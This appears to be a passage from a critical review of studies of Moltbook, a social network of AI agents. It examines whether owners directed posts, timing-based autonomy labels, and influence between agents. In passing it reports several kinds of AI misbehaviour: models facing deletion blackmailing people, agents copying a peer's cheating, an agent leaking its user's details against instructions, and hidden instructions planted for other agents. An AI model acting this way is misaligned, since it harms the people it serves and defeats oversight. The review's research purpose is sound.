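They allow one exception, which is that an agent more likely acted on its own if it posts about an event with a known time sooner than a person could have written and sent an instruction. A slow reaction doesn't show whether the owner directed the post. Fast reactions should be rare on Moltbook, since an agent that wakes every thirty minutes has only a 1 in 30 chance of waking within a minute of an event. A fast reaction also rules out only instructions given after the event. If an owner told an agent last week to post whenever a token's price jumps, the agent will post just as fast, and the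 conjecture is about this kind of advance instruction.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used text patterns to search posts for private information, such as credentials, locations or the owner's identity, and found it in 26.8% of them. They regard this information as a possible sign that the owner directed the post, but don't treat its absence as evidence either way. It is weak evidence of direction, because details from an owner's ordinary requests can end up in a post that the owner never asked for.

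### From possible to probable

The argument shows that a hidden instruction is always possible, but not that it is always likely. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an owner directed a post = odds before reading it × (how common such posts are among directed posts / how common they are among undirected posts).

Suppose that owners direct one post in ten, and that advertisements for a particular app are twenty times as common among directed posts as among the rest. The odds that an owner directed such an advertisement are 1/9 × 20, or about 2.2 to 1, which is a probability of 69%. If thank-you notes are equally common in both groups, the probability for those stays at 10%. The content of a post can therefore help an outsider judge whether an owner directed it, though not with certainty.

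Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that attribution is not a problem awaiting better tools. A spam filter works without proving what a sender intended. But people who build spam filters have messages they know to be spam, and nobody has a comparable set of Moltbook posts that owners are known to have directed, so nobody can fill in the numbers in the formula. The Network Contagion Research Institute analysed about 47,000 posts and called attribution "fundamentally ambiguous". Li criticises the institute for treating the difficulty as a conclusion. The criticism is fair, but Li's own method lacks the same numbers.

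*When Agents Talk* (2026) takes a broader view of direction. It describes an agent as a "programmable persona" that is not fully autonomous, because its owner writes the files that set its beliefs, tone and posting rules. On this view, almost every post is directed to some extent. But the study also notes that some owners probably give their agents a good deal of latitude, and an outsider judging a particular post would want to know how much that agent had.

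### Comparing groups of accounts

Zerhoudi and colleagues don't try to tell whether an owner directed a single post, but they argue that groups of accounts can still be compared. They scored accounts on karma, a verified email address, the ratio of followers to accounts followed, a verified link to an owner, and the ratio of comments to posts. They compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%, about 18,750 accounts each. One-shot accounts made up 52% of the low-scoring group and 18% of the high-scoring group. High-scoring accounts also took part in more communities (2.31 on average, against 1.15) and received more upvotes.

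With groups this large, chance has little effect on the averages. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error. By that limit, a share measured across 18,750 independent accounts is within about one percentage point of the true share, with 95% confidence.

But this precision applies to behaviour, not to direction. Suppose that owners direct a share w of a group's accounts, and that some behaviour has an average of a among the directed accounts and b among the others. The group's average is then

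m = w · a + (1 − w) · b.

Researchers can measure m very accurately and still not know w, because a and b are also unknown. The comparison shows that high-scoring accounts behave differently, but not which group's owners intervened more. Owners of high-scoring accounts may direct them more often, or they may have chosen better models and kept the agents running longer. The scores also depend partly on behaviour, since an account that posts once has little chance to earn karma.

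### What a timer alone would produce

Li's timing method labels an account autonomous if its coefficient of variation (CoV) is below 0.5 and human-influenced if it is above 1.0. The calculations below, which are not from Li's paper, test the method on hypothetical agents that run only on a timer, with no owner intervening.

Suppose an agent wakes at equal intervals and posts with probability p each time, regardless of what it did before. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Dividing the second by the first gives

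CoV = √(1 − p).

Li would therefore label the agent autonomous only if p is above 0.75. An agent that finds nothing worth posting on half of its visits has a CoV of 0.71 and counts as undecided. Lewis makes the same objection without the calculation, and adds that an agent's schedule can also be disturbed by mentions, rate limits, a laptop shutting down or an owner running out of paid model use.

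Skipping visits at random cannot by itself push the CoV above 1.0, but one long gap can. If an account has n equal intervals and one gap that is k times as long,

CoV = (k − 1) · √n / (n + k).

| Agent that runs only on a timer | CoV | Li's label |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at 90% of visits, at random | 0.32 | Autonomous |
| Posts at 50% of visits, at random | 0.71 | Undecided |
| Posts at 10% of visits, at random | 0.95 | Undecided |
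| Posts every 4 hours for two days, then every 30 minutes for one day | 1.17 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every 4 hours for 40 intervals, plus one 44-hour gap | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
| The same, with a 68-hour gap | 1.78 | Human-influenced |

The fourth row simulates Moltbook's February 5 switch to more frequent visits. An agent that posted at every visit and adopted the new schedule immediately could look human-influenced just because its schedule changed.

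The gap matters more, because Li's data include the outage after the security breach. If an account posts exactly every four hours except for one 44-hour gap, its CoV is above 1.0 whenever it has between 2 and 76 four-hour intervals, and at most 73 fit in the two weeks. Li would therefore label every such account human-influenced if it posted on both sides of the outage. Accounts that post less often are less likely to be mislabeled this way, because the gap must be about six times an account's usual interval to push its CoV above 1.0.

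Li's methods section does not mention removing the outage. It describes only one filter, which drops intervals shorter than one second, and none of the robustness checks excludes the outage. The outage can't explain all of the irregular accounts, since 37,130 of the 55,932 agents first posted after Li's initial collection period, and therefore after the restart. But it may explain part of the difference between the 15.3% of accounts that Li labels autonomous over the full two weeks and the 39% to 48% in windows after the restart. Li attributes part of the difference to short windows hiding irregularity, which is also plausible. Li has published the code and derived data, so other researchers could calculate each account's CoV separately for the posts before and after the outage.

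The method may also mislabel accounts that post regularly. An agent that followed the early checklist, which suggested posting again after a day, would be quite regular. If it waited 24 hours and then posted with a probability of one half at each four-hourly visit, its CoV would be 0.20. But the accounts that Li labels autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, and a four-hour timer allows only six visits. Even with a thirty-minute timer, 11.3 posts a day means posting at about one visit in four, and choosing those visits at random would give a CoV of 0.87. An instruction or script to post about every two hours would better explain these accounts' behaviour. Some of the accounts labelled autonomous may therefore be among those that their owners had programmed most tightly.

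### The outage as a check on the labels

Li's main check on the labels is that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the outage had irregular timing. But it is unclear what the outage interrupted. Li gives its length as both 44 hours and about 68, and agents were active while it lasted. Lewis quotes Moltbook posts from February 1 and 2, and *Form Without Function*, by Zerhoudi and colleagues, reports a spike in activity around those days. Agents that kept posting would have shorter gaps than the ones in the table.

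Li also explains the agents' return in two incompatible ways. In one passage, every agent needed new credentials, so agents on timers stayed away until their owners noticed. In another, agents on timers "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed posting before people re-engaged. If the first explanation is right, the accounts that returned first were those whose owners were paying attention. An attentive owner may dictate posts, but may also restore the connection and let the agent post on its timer.

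The gap alone could have produced this result. If an account posted before the outage and again within six hours of the restart, its record includes the long gap, which raises its CoV no matter who was running it. Many accounts in the comparison group had no such gap because they had stopped posting before the outage or started after it. The first accounts to return would therefore probably include more irregular ones even if owners had prompted none of them. A fair test would label accounts using only their posts from before the outage. The difference also shrinks if the comparison uses the overall share in the full data, 54.8%, instead of the 36.9% from Li's earlier data.

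The labels have little other support. In the full data, timing had almost no association with promotional wording or with features of the owners' X accounts (both 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). Li infers that timing and content capture different dimensions of human influence, but it is just as possible that one or both do not capture it at all.

Li does report one link between the labels and the text. A language model rated how natural posts sounded on a scale of 1 to 5, and groups of similar posts dominated by irregular accounts averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for groups that leaned autonomous. But one of the irregular groups consists of 118 copies of one karma-trading message, so a few spammers may account for much of the difference. Li is also inconsistent about these ratings, writing in the methods section that they cover every post and in the limitations section that no such analysis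 exists for the extended data.

### Irregular accounts at machine speed

Zerhoudi and colleagues give a more direct reason to doubt that irregular timing means a person is typing. In *Form Without Function*, they took the 100 most active accounts that were still active in the last two days of their data and measured the time between each account's actions. Of these accounts, 99 had a CoV of 0.7 or more, which they classed as irregular. Yet the 100 accounts had median intervals of less than four minutes, and often less than one minute. The busiest produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median interval of 0.012 seconds.

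These accounts were irregular because they acted in bursts. An agent that wakes exactly every four hours and makes five comments in quick succession has four intervals near zero for every long one, so its CoV is about 2. With m actions per visit, the CoV is about √(m − 1). This result contradicts the general principle behind Li's labels, that automated activity is predictable and human intervention makes it irregular. It does not directly test the labels themselves, because Li avoids most of this problem by leaving out comments and also uses a higher cut-off.

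Zerhoudi and colleagues also pooled 545,833 intervals from these accounts and found that 26.1% were shorter than a second. The pooled intervals did not fit an exponential distribution, which they would follow if actions happened independently at one constant rate. But mixing fast and slow accounts produces more very short and very long intervals than that distribution would, even if each account acts at random at its own steady rate, so the figures for individual accounts are better evidence of automation.

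Lewis argues that people were not puppeteering particular agents, because no human could plausibly have sustained their posting speed. Eudaemon_0, the agent that campaigned for encrypted messaging, once published comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart, and 48% of the intervals between its comments were under five seconds.

That is convincing if puppeteering means typing each comment or prompting it by hand. But a timestamp only records when software sent a comment, and the owner may still have decided what it would say. No model can write 763 characters in a thousandth of a second, so both comments must have existed before the software sent the first. An owner could have written them in advance, or told the agent to promote the same idea in every thread. Li found equally short intervals in the comment farm and attributed them to a human operator running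 a script. High speed is good evidence that an account is automated, but an automated account can still follow detailed orders from its owner.

*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more cautious. The most prolific account it studied published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every 3.4 minutes, which suggests automation. But the study did not verify that the accounts were non-human, and limits its findings to agent-like text. It proposes checking whether each account keeps a consistent style. A sudden change could mean that the owner dictated a post or switched to another model.

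### Evidence that would settle attribution

The most obvious remedy is for the platform to publish each agent's instructions, which Zerhoudi and colleagues say could partly solve the problem. Readers could then see whether an owner's instructions had asked for a religion, but they still wouldn't see a private message sent an hour before the post. Agents can also rewrite their own files, so the platform would need to show when each change was made and who made it.

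An experiment with known instructions shows how much such files can explain. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 scheduled sessions each. Four of them differed from a default agent only in their personality files:

| Agent | Words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences |
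|---|---|---|
| Oracle (speaks rarely) | 9 | 3.2 |
| Mirror (agreeable) | 84 | 7.7 |
| Default | 92 | 10.8 |
| Contrarian (argues) | 122 | 32.7 |
| Explainer (teaches) | 261 | 10.6 |

The files clearly mattered, though there was only one agent per personality and each session's prompt included an instruction to follow the file. All of these agents ran on a schedule, so timing alone would not reveal which ones had a custom personality. Length wouldn't be a reliable guide either. An agent with the default personality averaged 216 words when it ran on Claude Opus 4.7 instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, although its session prompt was also worded slightly differently. An outsider can't tell whether an agent is long-winded because of its owner's file or its model, so a platform would have to disclose the model as well.

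Signed logs would provide evidence about individual posts. For each post, the agent's software could record whether a timer or a message from the owner started the run, which model wrote the text, and which files and messages were in its context. The signature would make later changes to the record detectable. The platform could publish a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the private material and let an auditor inspect the original.

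OpenClaw normally runs on the owner's computer, where the owner could alter the software and sign a false record. Reliable logs would need a host that the owner doesn't control, or hardware that certifies which program ran. Even then, an owner could paste in text from elsewhere unless the log also covered how the model produced the post.

Moltbook's verification puzzle tests whether an account can solve it, so passing doesn't show who chose what to post. *When Agents Talk* reports that people bypassed agent verification to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for other agents. Lewis notes that Moltbook briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing a challenge, then reinstated it.

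Researchers could get the labelled cases that Li lacks by running a few hundred accounts themselves. They would dictate some posts, suggest topics for others and let timers trigger the rest, keeping a private record of which was which. Other researchers would then try to sort the posts using only public data. Wilson and colleagues' experiment comes close, but all of their agents ran on a schedule and none published dictated posts.

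Such a test would measure how often a method is wrong, and this could rescue the comparison of groups. Suppose that a method flags 80% of directed posts and wrongly flags 20% of the others. In the earlier equation these are a and b, so the directed share follows from the share of posts flagged:

w = (m − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2).

If the method flagged 32% of the forum's posts, researchers would estimate that owners had directed about 20% of all posts. Only half of the flagged posts would be directed, so the method would still be a poor guide to any single post. The estimate would also depend on how closely the planted agents resembled ordinary ones, and researchers may not think of the instructions that real owners give.

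## Do agents influence one another, or do similar models write similar text?

Even if researchers could confirm that no owner had directed a post, they would not know whether the agent had taken the idea from another agent. Two agents that run on the same model, follow the same checklist and see the same news may write much the same post without reading each other's posts. The society reading requires agents to influence one another, while on the mass-production reading most of their agreement would remain without that influence.

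### Why the records cannot separate influence from similarity

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. But they may have become friends because they both enjoy taking risks, or the bridge may have been collapsing. Restraining Joey would make Ian less likely to jump only if Joey had influenced him.

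Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to form links. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unrecorded trait affects both individuals' links and their behavior, observational data cannot in general separate homophily from contagion. On Moltbook, the unrecorded traits include an agent's model and its personality file.

Suppose that half of all agents run on model A, which writes about memory in 30% of its posts, and half on model B, which does so in 10%. What agents read has no effect on what they write, but 80% of links join two agents with the same model. If one agent has just written about memory, the chance that a linked agent's next post is also about memory is 23.0%. If it wrote about something else, the chance is 19.3%. The chances differ because the first post is a clue to its author's model, which the linked agent probably shares, but the difference can look like influence.

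To solve this, researchers need to record either the part of the trait that affects behaviour or the part that affects links. Longer histories of the same agents aren't enough. One-way links, which are common on Moltbook, don't solve it either. Suppose A comments on B, but B never comments on A. If B influences A, B's posts should predict A's later posts better than A's posts predict B's. But Shalizi and Thomas show that the same asymmetry can appear without influence when the accounts that attract links differ systematically from those that make them. Popular authors on Moltbook may well run on different models from the agents that comment on them.

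Agents may not sort strongly by model on Moltbook, because so many agents of every kind post in "general". Common causes are probably the bigger problem. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats this problem separately from sorting, as environmental confounding, in which linked individuals share surroundings that affect them both. Moltbook agents download the same instruction file, and many of their owners probably follow the same AI news.

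### Which models the accounts run

Few agents name their model, so researchers have little more than general descriptions of which models the agents use. Zerhoudi and colleagues write in *Behind the Prompt* that accounts typically run Claude or GPT, but give no count. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) also lists Gemini as an example.

A post's text might show which model wrote it. According to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), classifiers can distinguish the GPT, Claude and Gemini families by their word choice, even after the text is rewritten or translated. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) identifies which system answered a consumer question from a single stored answer. It also describes a more precise method, LLMmap, which recognises 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from their responses to eight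 specially written prompts.

These methods would be harder to use on Moltbook. LLMmap needs answers to its own prompts, and an outsider can't make an agent reply. Passive classifiers need only text, but personality files also change the text, so a classifier could mistake an unusual personality for a different model. A classifier trained on three families would assign every post to one of them, including posts by other models and text an owner had typed. Researchers would first need to test it on forum posts from agents whose models they knew. Even then, it would identify a model's family but not its version.

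The version matters because a model update can look like social change. If 60% of agents use a model that includes some phrase in 2% of its posts, and a new version includes it in 8%, the phrase's share across the forum rises from 2% to 5.6% even if the other agents stay at 2%. If owners switch on different days, the share climbs gradually, as it would if agents were copying one another. Each agent that switches would also appear to have changed its habits after spending time on the forum.

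### Drift over time

Li and colleagues make the most direct attempt to test for socialization, which they define as change in agents' behaviour that comes from interaction rather than from their own drift or outside events. They used 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments from launch to February 8, after removing posts that had appeared more than 1,000 times. They converted each post into an embedding with MiniLM, a small model.

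Li and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each day's posts across the whole forum. The daily averages soon became almost identical, though individual posts stayed dissimilar. Posts also stopped getting closer to their ten nearest neighbours after about three days. Li and colleagues conclude that the forum's average content stabilised quickly without the posts becoming uniform.

The stable centre is largely a result of averaging. If two days each have N posts drawn from the same unchanging mix, and two posts have an average similarity of s, the similarity of the daily averages is about

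s / (s + (1 − s)/N).

When s is 0.1, this is 0.69 for 20 posts a day and 0.999 for 10,000. The interaction data contain 19 agents for January 28 and more than 6,000 for January 31. The averages would therefore have appeared to stabilise even if the mix of posts had never changed.

The same arithmetic affects the measure of individual drift. Li and colleagues split the posts of each agent with at least ten posts into an earlier and a later half, then measured the distance between the averages of the two halves. They found modest drift, with less among agents that posted more. But if an agent never changes and its posts have an average similarity of 0.3, its measured drift is about 0.32 with ten posts and 0.04 with a hundred. Li and colleagues mention that small samples may explain the variation among less active agents.

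Their results on direction are more informative. Agents did not drift in a common direction, and were as likely to move away from the forum's average as towards it. Random noise could hide a small shift in a single agent, but not a strong general convergence.

### Response to votes

To test whether agents learn from votes, Li and colleagues divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups, for example of ten. They took the top and bottom 30% of one group by score, then checked whether the next group was closer to the successful posts and further from the unsuccessful ones. Their measure is

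net progress = change in distance from the bottom posts − change in distance from the top posts.

If an agent's next posts are 0.06 further from its least popular posts and 0.05 closer to its most popular ones, its net progress is 0.06 − (−0.05) = 0.11. Li and colleagues then shuffled the scores within each group and repeated the calculation. Shuffling keeps the agent's own drift but breaks any connection with votes. The real and shuffled results were both centred on zero and overlapped almost completely, and the same happened when they compared wording instead of embeddings.

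This is a good design, but agents may not have had much to learn from votes. Because upvotes on Moltbook were extremely concentrated, many groups probably contained posts with equal or nearly equal scores, which makes the choice of top and bottom posts arbitrary. Agents also can't respond to scores they never check or don't remember.

Feng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *MoltNet*, that agents respond strongly to social rewards. For each agent, they calculated the share of posts that came after its highest-voted one. This share was around 60% for agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% as karma decreased.

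The comparison with 50% is misleading for agents with few posts. If each of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be the most popular, on average (n − 1)/2n of them will come after it. That is 33% for three posts and 45% for ten, so low-karma agents may have a lower share just because they posted less. Still, the 60% suggests that successful agents' best posts tended to come early. A reward could have encouraged those agents to keep posting, or early posts could have received more votes because fewer posts were competing for attention.

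Feng and colleagues also report that agents moved away from their stated personas after their most popular post. Among 9,214 agents with a usable profile and enough posts, 71.0% wrote posts that were less similar to their profile afterwards, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But similarity also falls with time. When Feng and colleagues looked at agents active for at least a week, without taking votes into account, it fell from 0.509 after the first day to 0.476 after the seventh. An agent's first posts are often introductions, which naturally resemble its profile.

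Token-minting posts make up 57.2% of the MoltNet corpus and could add to the decline, since code for claiming tokens resembles hardly any persona. But they probably don't explain all of it. If other agents were equally likely to move either way, about 42% of the 9,214 agents, or about 3,900, would have had to switch from conversation to minting to produce the 71.0%. Ayan's figures imply that only about 2,700 agents started with an ordinary post and also wrote transactional ones.

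Splitting each agent's history at a randomly chosen post would show how much of the decline is unrelated to votes. Li and colleagues' test used shuffled scores for a similar purpose and found no response, so the evidence that upvotes change what agents write is weak.

### Response to what agents read

Li and colleagues next tested whether commenting on a post made an agent's own later posts more similar to it. They compared the agent's posts before and after the comment, using windows such as 20 posts on each side. As a baseline, they used random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on. Again, the changes in similarity were centred on zero and largely matched the baseline, a pattern Li and colleagues call "interaction without influence".

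The test partly avoids the problem that Shalizi and Thomas describe. If two agents have always written alike because they share a model, the similarity is there before and after the comment, so it cancels out. Homophily is also more likely to create false signs of influence than to hide real influence, so a negative result is more believable than a positive one would have been.

However, the negative result applies to a small group of agents. An agent needs 40 posts to fill both windows, and the average author in the corpus wrote about 7.5. The ten most active commenters wrote about 42% of all comments, and they included EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, two of the accounts in the comment farm. If these accounts posted often enough to qualify and every comment counts as a separate event, scripts may have strongly affected the result.

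The baseline may also contain some of the influence it is supposed to exclude, because an agent reads many posts in its feed without commenting on them. If it learns as much from those posts as from the ones it comments on, the two groups will look the same despite the influence.

Averaging makes rare influence hard to detect. Suppose an agent takes up an idea in one of its next 20 posts, and that post has a similarity of 0.6 to the original post while the others stay at 0.1. The average for the 20-post window rises by 0.025. If this happened after every comment, the distribution would clearly shift, but if it happened after one comment in a hundred, the overall average would rise by only 0.00025.

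Some forms of adaptation would never appear in posts. An agent might read a warning, start checking add-ons before installing them, and continue to post about music. Embeddings could detect a widespread change of subject, but not most changes in what agents do privately. The data also cover only twelve days, which is too short to detect habits that form over months. Researchers could test the method by rewriting a known share of later posts to borrow from earlier ones, then seeing how large that share must be before the method detects the borrowing.

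Li and colleagues also looked for lasting leaders by ranking agents each day with PageRank, which gives an account a high score if other high-scoring accounts comment on it. The leading agents kept changing. The researchers then published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 of them, a third, received any comment, and only one received valid recommendations. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents have no shared memory. But *Form Without Function* found that about a third of posts across the whole forum received comments in the week after February 5, so the lack of comments may only mean that few agents saw the questions.

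### Negative replies

Replies are a better place to look for immediate influence, because an agent has probably read the message it answers. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) used a classifier to label nearly 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments, up to May 6, as negative, neutral or positive. The classifier agreed with human judgement on 84% of 300 test messages. The table compares how agents replied to negative messages with the result of randomly reassigning the labels of all replies.

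| Reply to a negative message | Observed | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.67% | 19.56% |
| Neutral | 53.36% | 53.74% |
| Positive | 16.97% | 26.70% |

Most replies to negative messages were neutral, and Ben Chaabane and colleagues conclude from this that agents neutralise negativity. But neutral replies were just as common when replies were shuffled among messages, so they don't depend on the message being negative. Compared with the shuffled data, negative messages got about ten percentage points more negative replies and about ten points fewer positive ones.

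Some of this difference depends on the most active agents. When Ben chaabane and colleagues removed the top 10%, the negative share fell to 23.46%. If the shuffled value stayed near 19.56%, more than half of the difference disappeared. The rest may come from shared subject matter, since a helpful reply about a serious software fault may contain words the classifier treats as negative. Ben chaabane and colleagues describe the reply links as associations, not as evidence of cause.

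The study found no sign that negativity built up from one day to the next. The sentiment of posts had a correlation of 0.550 with the sentiment of comments on the same day and 0.540 with the sentiment of comments on the next day. If negative posts had a delayed effect, the next-day correlation should have been higher. A slow change in the forum's subjects or population could produce both correlations.

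Feng and colleagues report a similar pattern for open hostility towards another agent. Hostile comments made up 3.6% of the comments on ordinary posts and 13.7% of those on hostile posts. After a hostile first comment, the share rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. The first comparison probably reflects some response to the post. The second is weaker evidence of influence, because a provocative post can cause both the first hostile comment and the later ones even if the commenters ignore one another.

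Complaints about token minting are better evidence that the feed influences new posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 different posts that discussed minting in communities devoted to other subjects, and classified 305 of them as complaints. One agent complained that 90% of its feed consisted of data blobs. An agent posting on a timer could hardly have written that without seeing minting posts or another agent's complaint about them. However, the agent was responding to current conditions on the forum, and its complaint doesn't show that its later behaviour changed.

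### Mentions that seem to spread

Zerhoudi and colleagues treat the spread of subjects in *Behind the Prompt* like an epidemic. They searched for mentions of 47 capabilities and sorted them into benign (such as Python), dual-use (such as trading) and risky (such as software exploits). In their model, a community becomes active when an agent mentions a capability and inactive when the mentions stop. The reproduction number R₀ is the average number of other communities that one active community would activate if none were active yet. They estimate it as

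R₀ = 1/(1 − f),

where f is the share of agents that mentioned a given kind of capability, out of the 18,350 that mentioned any. The shares in the table follow from the published R₀ values.

| Kind of capability | f | R₀ | p-value with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | 72% | 3.53 | below 0.001 |
| Benign | 57% | 2.33 | 0.005 |
| Risky | 21% | 1.26 | 0.993 |

In epidemiology, an R₀ above 1 means that an infection can sustain itself, but this formula gives an R₀ above 1 for any f above zero, as Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge. If 72% of agents mentioned trading or automation because their owners were interested in it, R₀ would be 3.53 even if no agent had read another's post. The formula also assumes that the epidemic has reached a steady state and that f is the share infected at one time. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead use the share of agents that ever mentioned a capability,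 which can only grow.

The "resist suppression" claim has the same flaw. The paper states that reducing transmission by some percentage reduces R₀ by the same percentage, so a 30% reduction should lower the dual-use value to 2.47 and the risky value to 0.88, below the threshold of 1. But the paper gives 2.01 for dual-use, which comes from reducing f by 30% and applying the formula again. R₀ calculated that way can never fall below 1, however large the reduction.

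Mentions doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours, but the forum was also growing fast. In Li and colleagues' data, the number of active agents more than doubled from January 30 to January 31.

The shuffle test is more useful. Zerhoudi and colleagues randomly reassigned the mentions' timestamps 1,000 times, keeping each agent in its original communities. Benign and dual-use mentions were more clustered in time than in the shuffled versions, but risky mentions were not. If the p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as much clustering as the real data, risky mentions were less clustered than in almost every shuffle.

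Mentions would cluster if agents picked up subjects from each other. They would also cluster if a popular new tool or a jump in a token's price made many agents write about the same thing on the same day, or if individual agents mentioned a capability several times in one visit. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that similar prompts could explain the pattern. The test therefore gives no sign that risky mentions spread between agents, and its evidence that the other two kinds spread is ambiguous.

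### Experiments with known models

Controlled experiments show that language models can influence one another. *Got a Secret?* (2026) contrasts the inertia on Moltbook with earlier experiments in which groups of models formed shared conventions just by interacting, and committed minorities could then change them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied such conventions in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. *Got a Secret?* also includes a simulated forum. In an extreme case there, an agent read posts that treated revealing sensitive details about users as normal, then revealed such details about its own user in 27 of 29 messages, despite explicit instructions not to.

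*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) isolates the cause more clearly by placing agents in teams and randomly varying only what one peer said. Agents cheated more if the peer admitted to cheating and less if it honestly reported the problem. The honest message had the larger effect, partly because cheating was already common when the peer said nothing. Agents that cheated also repeated the peer's justification in their own words, so they had adopted its reasoning as well as its behaviour.

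The effect depended on the model. Agents running GPT and Kimi had usually written the expected answer into their code before the peer spoke, so the message came too late. The peer did influence DeepSeek and Qwen agents, which usually tried an honest solution first. If Moltbook's models differ in a similar way, an average over all agents could be close to zero even though some respond strongly, but nobody can check this without model names.

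These experiments are compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because a teammate's message about the current task is hard to ignore, while a Moltbook post is one item in a long feed, and the agent may not remember it at the next visit. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) does report lasting influence in a large network of agents. Agents first formed links with others whose writing had a similar gender style, then adjusted their own style towards their neighbours'. But separating these two steps without an experiment requires assumptions about the agents' unrecorded traits.

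### The missing baseline

The studies of Moltbook's records use shuffled scores, labels and times, or random posts, as baselines. Each baseline removes one possible cause of agreement, but none shows what the same agents would have written if they had never read one another's posts. That comparison would separate the influence agents have on one another from the tendency of similar models to write similar text.

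A researcher could make that comparison using agents with the same model, personality file and schedule. One group would read the real feed, a second would read no posts by other agents, and a third would read a random selection of real posts. All three would receive the same platform instructions and outside news. Any agreement in the isolated group would come from the model, the files and the news. Any additional agreement in the other two groups would measure the effect of reading other agents' posts. Comparing the real and random feeds would show how much the platform's choice of posts contributes.

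Researchers could do this without Meta's help, because OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer and a filter there could replace the feed before it reaches the model. Meta could run a much larger version by hiding selected posts from a random half of agents. Putting an invented word only in posts shown to one group would make the test especially clear, because any agent that used the word must have got it from those posts, directly or through other agents. Clearing the memory of half of that group would show whether the effect lasts beyond one visit.

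To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, such as a rise from 2% to 3% in the share of posts that mention a subject, each group would need about 3,800 independent posts at the usual 5% significance level. Posts by one agent resemble each other, so the real number would be higher. The groups would also have to post on separate copies of the forum. If they shared one, agents with a randomized feed could still read posts by agents that had seen the real feed, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

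## Which claims about alignment the records can support

The most worrying claims about Moltbook are that agents resent their owners, plan against them or coordinate out of sight. Most of these claims are based on something an agent posted. How strongly a post supports such a claim depends on how likely the agent would have been to write it if the claim were false.

### What a hostile post is evidence of

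Suppose an agent posts that machines should replace people. It may have a hostile goal, meaning that it would act against people if it got the chance. But its feed may also be full of rebellious-AI posts that it continues in the same role, or its owner may have told it to be provocative. The post is evidence of a hostile goal only if such a goal makes the post more likely than the alternatives do. The likelihood ratio measures this:

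likelihood ratio = P(hostile post | hostile goal) / P(hostile post | no hostile goal).

By Bayes' rule, the post multiplies the odds of a hostile goal by this ratio. The table uses invented numbers for 100,000 agents.

| Agents | Number | Chance of a hostile post in a month | Agents that write one |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hostile goal | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| With a provocative persona or prompt, but no hostile goal | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 |
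| All others | 94,900 | 1% | 949 |

An agent with a hostile goal has a 20% chance of writing something hostile, compared with an average of 2.95% for agents without one, so the likelihood ratio is about 6.8. A hostile post is evidence of a hostile goal, but it raises the probability only from 0.1% to 0.7%. Of the 2,969 agents that wrote something hostile, 2,949 had no hostile goal.

The result depends heavily on how openly a hostile agent would write. If most agents with hostile goals hid them, and only 1% of these agents posted anything hostile in a month, the ratio would be 0.34, and a hostile post would be evidence against a hostile goal. Further posts by the same agent may add little, because a persona file that explains the first post also explains later ones.

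Nobody knows how many Moltbook posts were directed by owners, because outsiders usually can't tell. But tests elsewhere show how much a single instruction can change a model's behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes experiments by Hopman and co-authors in which models that faced deletion blackmailed people. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 86% of cases. The rate fell to 18% after the researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

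Self-preservation may not explain the remaining 18%. The article also cites a finding by Macar and co-authors that sentences of self-preservation reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. Someone who saw only the blackmail message would have known neither of these things. On Moltbook, the corresponding instruction would be in a private file.

### Leaked credentials

The records better support claims about the text itself, since these don't depend on why an agent wrote it. One such claim is that agents publish secrets. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) searched 232,497 posts and 2.2 million comments from the forum's first twelve days for text formatted like private information. They found 48 possible API keys, 140 possible passwords and 7 possible seed phrases, which are lists of words that restore a cryptocurrency wallet.

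Some of these matches may not be real API keys. The software counted any string that began with "sk-" and continued for at least 20 suitable characters, so it would count the placeholder "sk-your-api-key-goes-here".

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested whether the credentials in their larger corpus worked. They could not confirm that any of the 14 different private keys and keys for services such as GitHub and Stripe were valid. They had too little context to tell whether another 79 passwords, access tokens and general API keys were valid. Some keys were several days old at the time of the tests, so their owners may have already cancelled them.

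The records show that agents published text that looks like credentials, but not that any agent exposed a working one. Researchers could establish that only by testing each key as soon as it appeared or getting confirmation from the service that issued it. A working key would be evidence that an agent had failed to protect its owner, which is an alignment problem in a broad sense, but it would not show that the agent had a goal of its own.

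### Malicious instructions and how researchers labelled them

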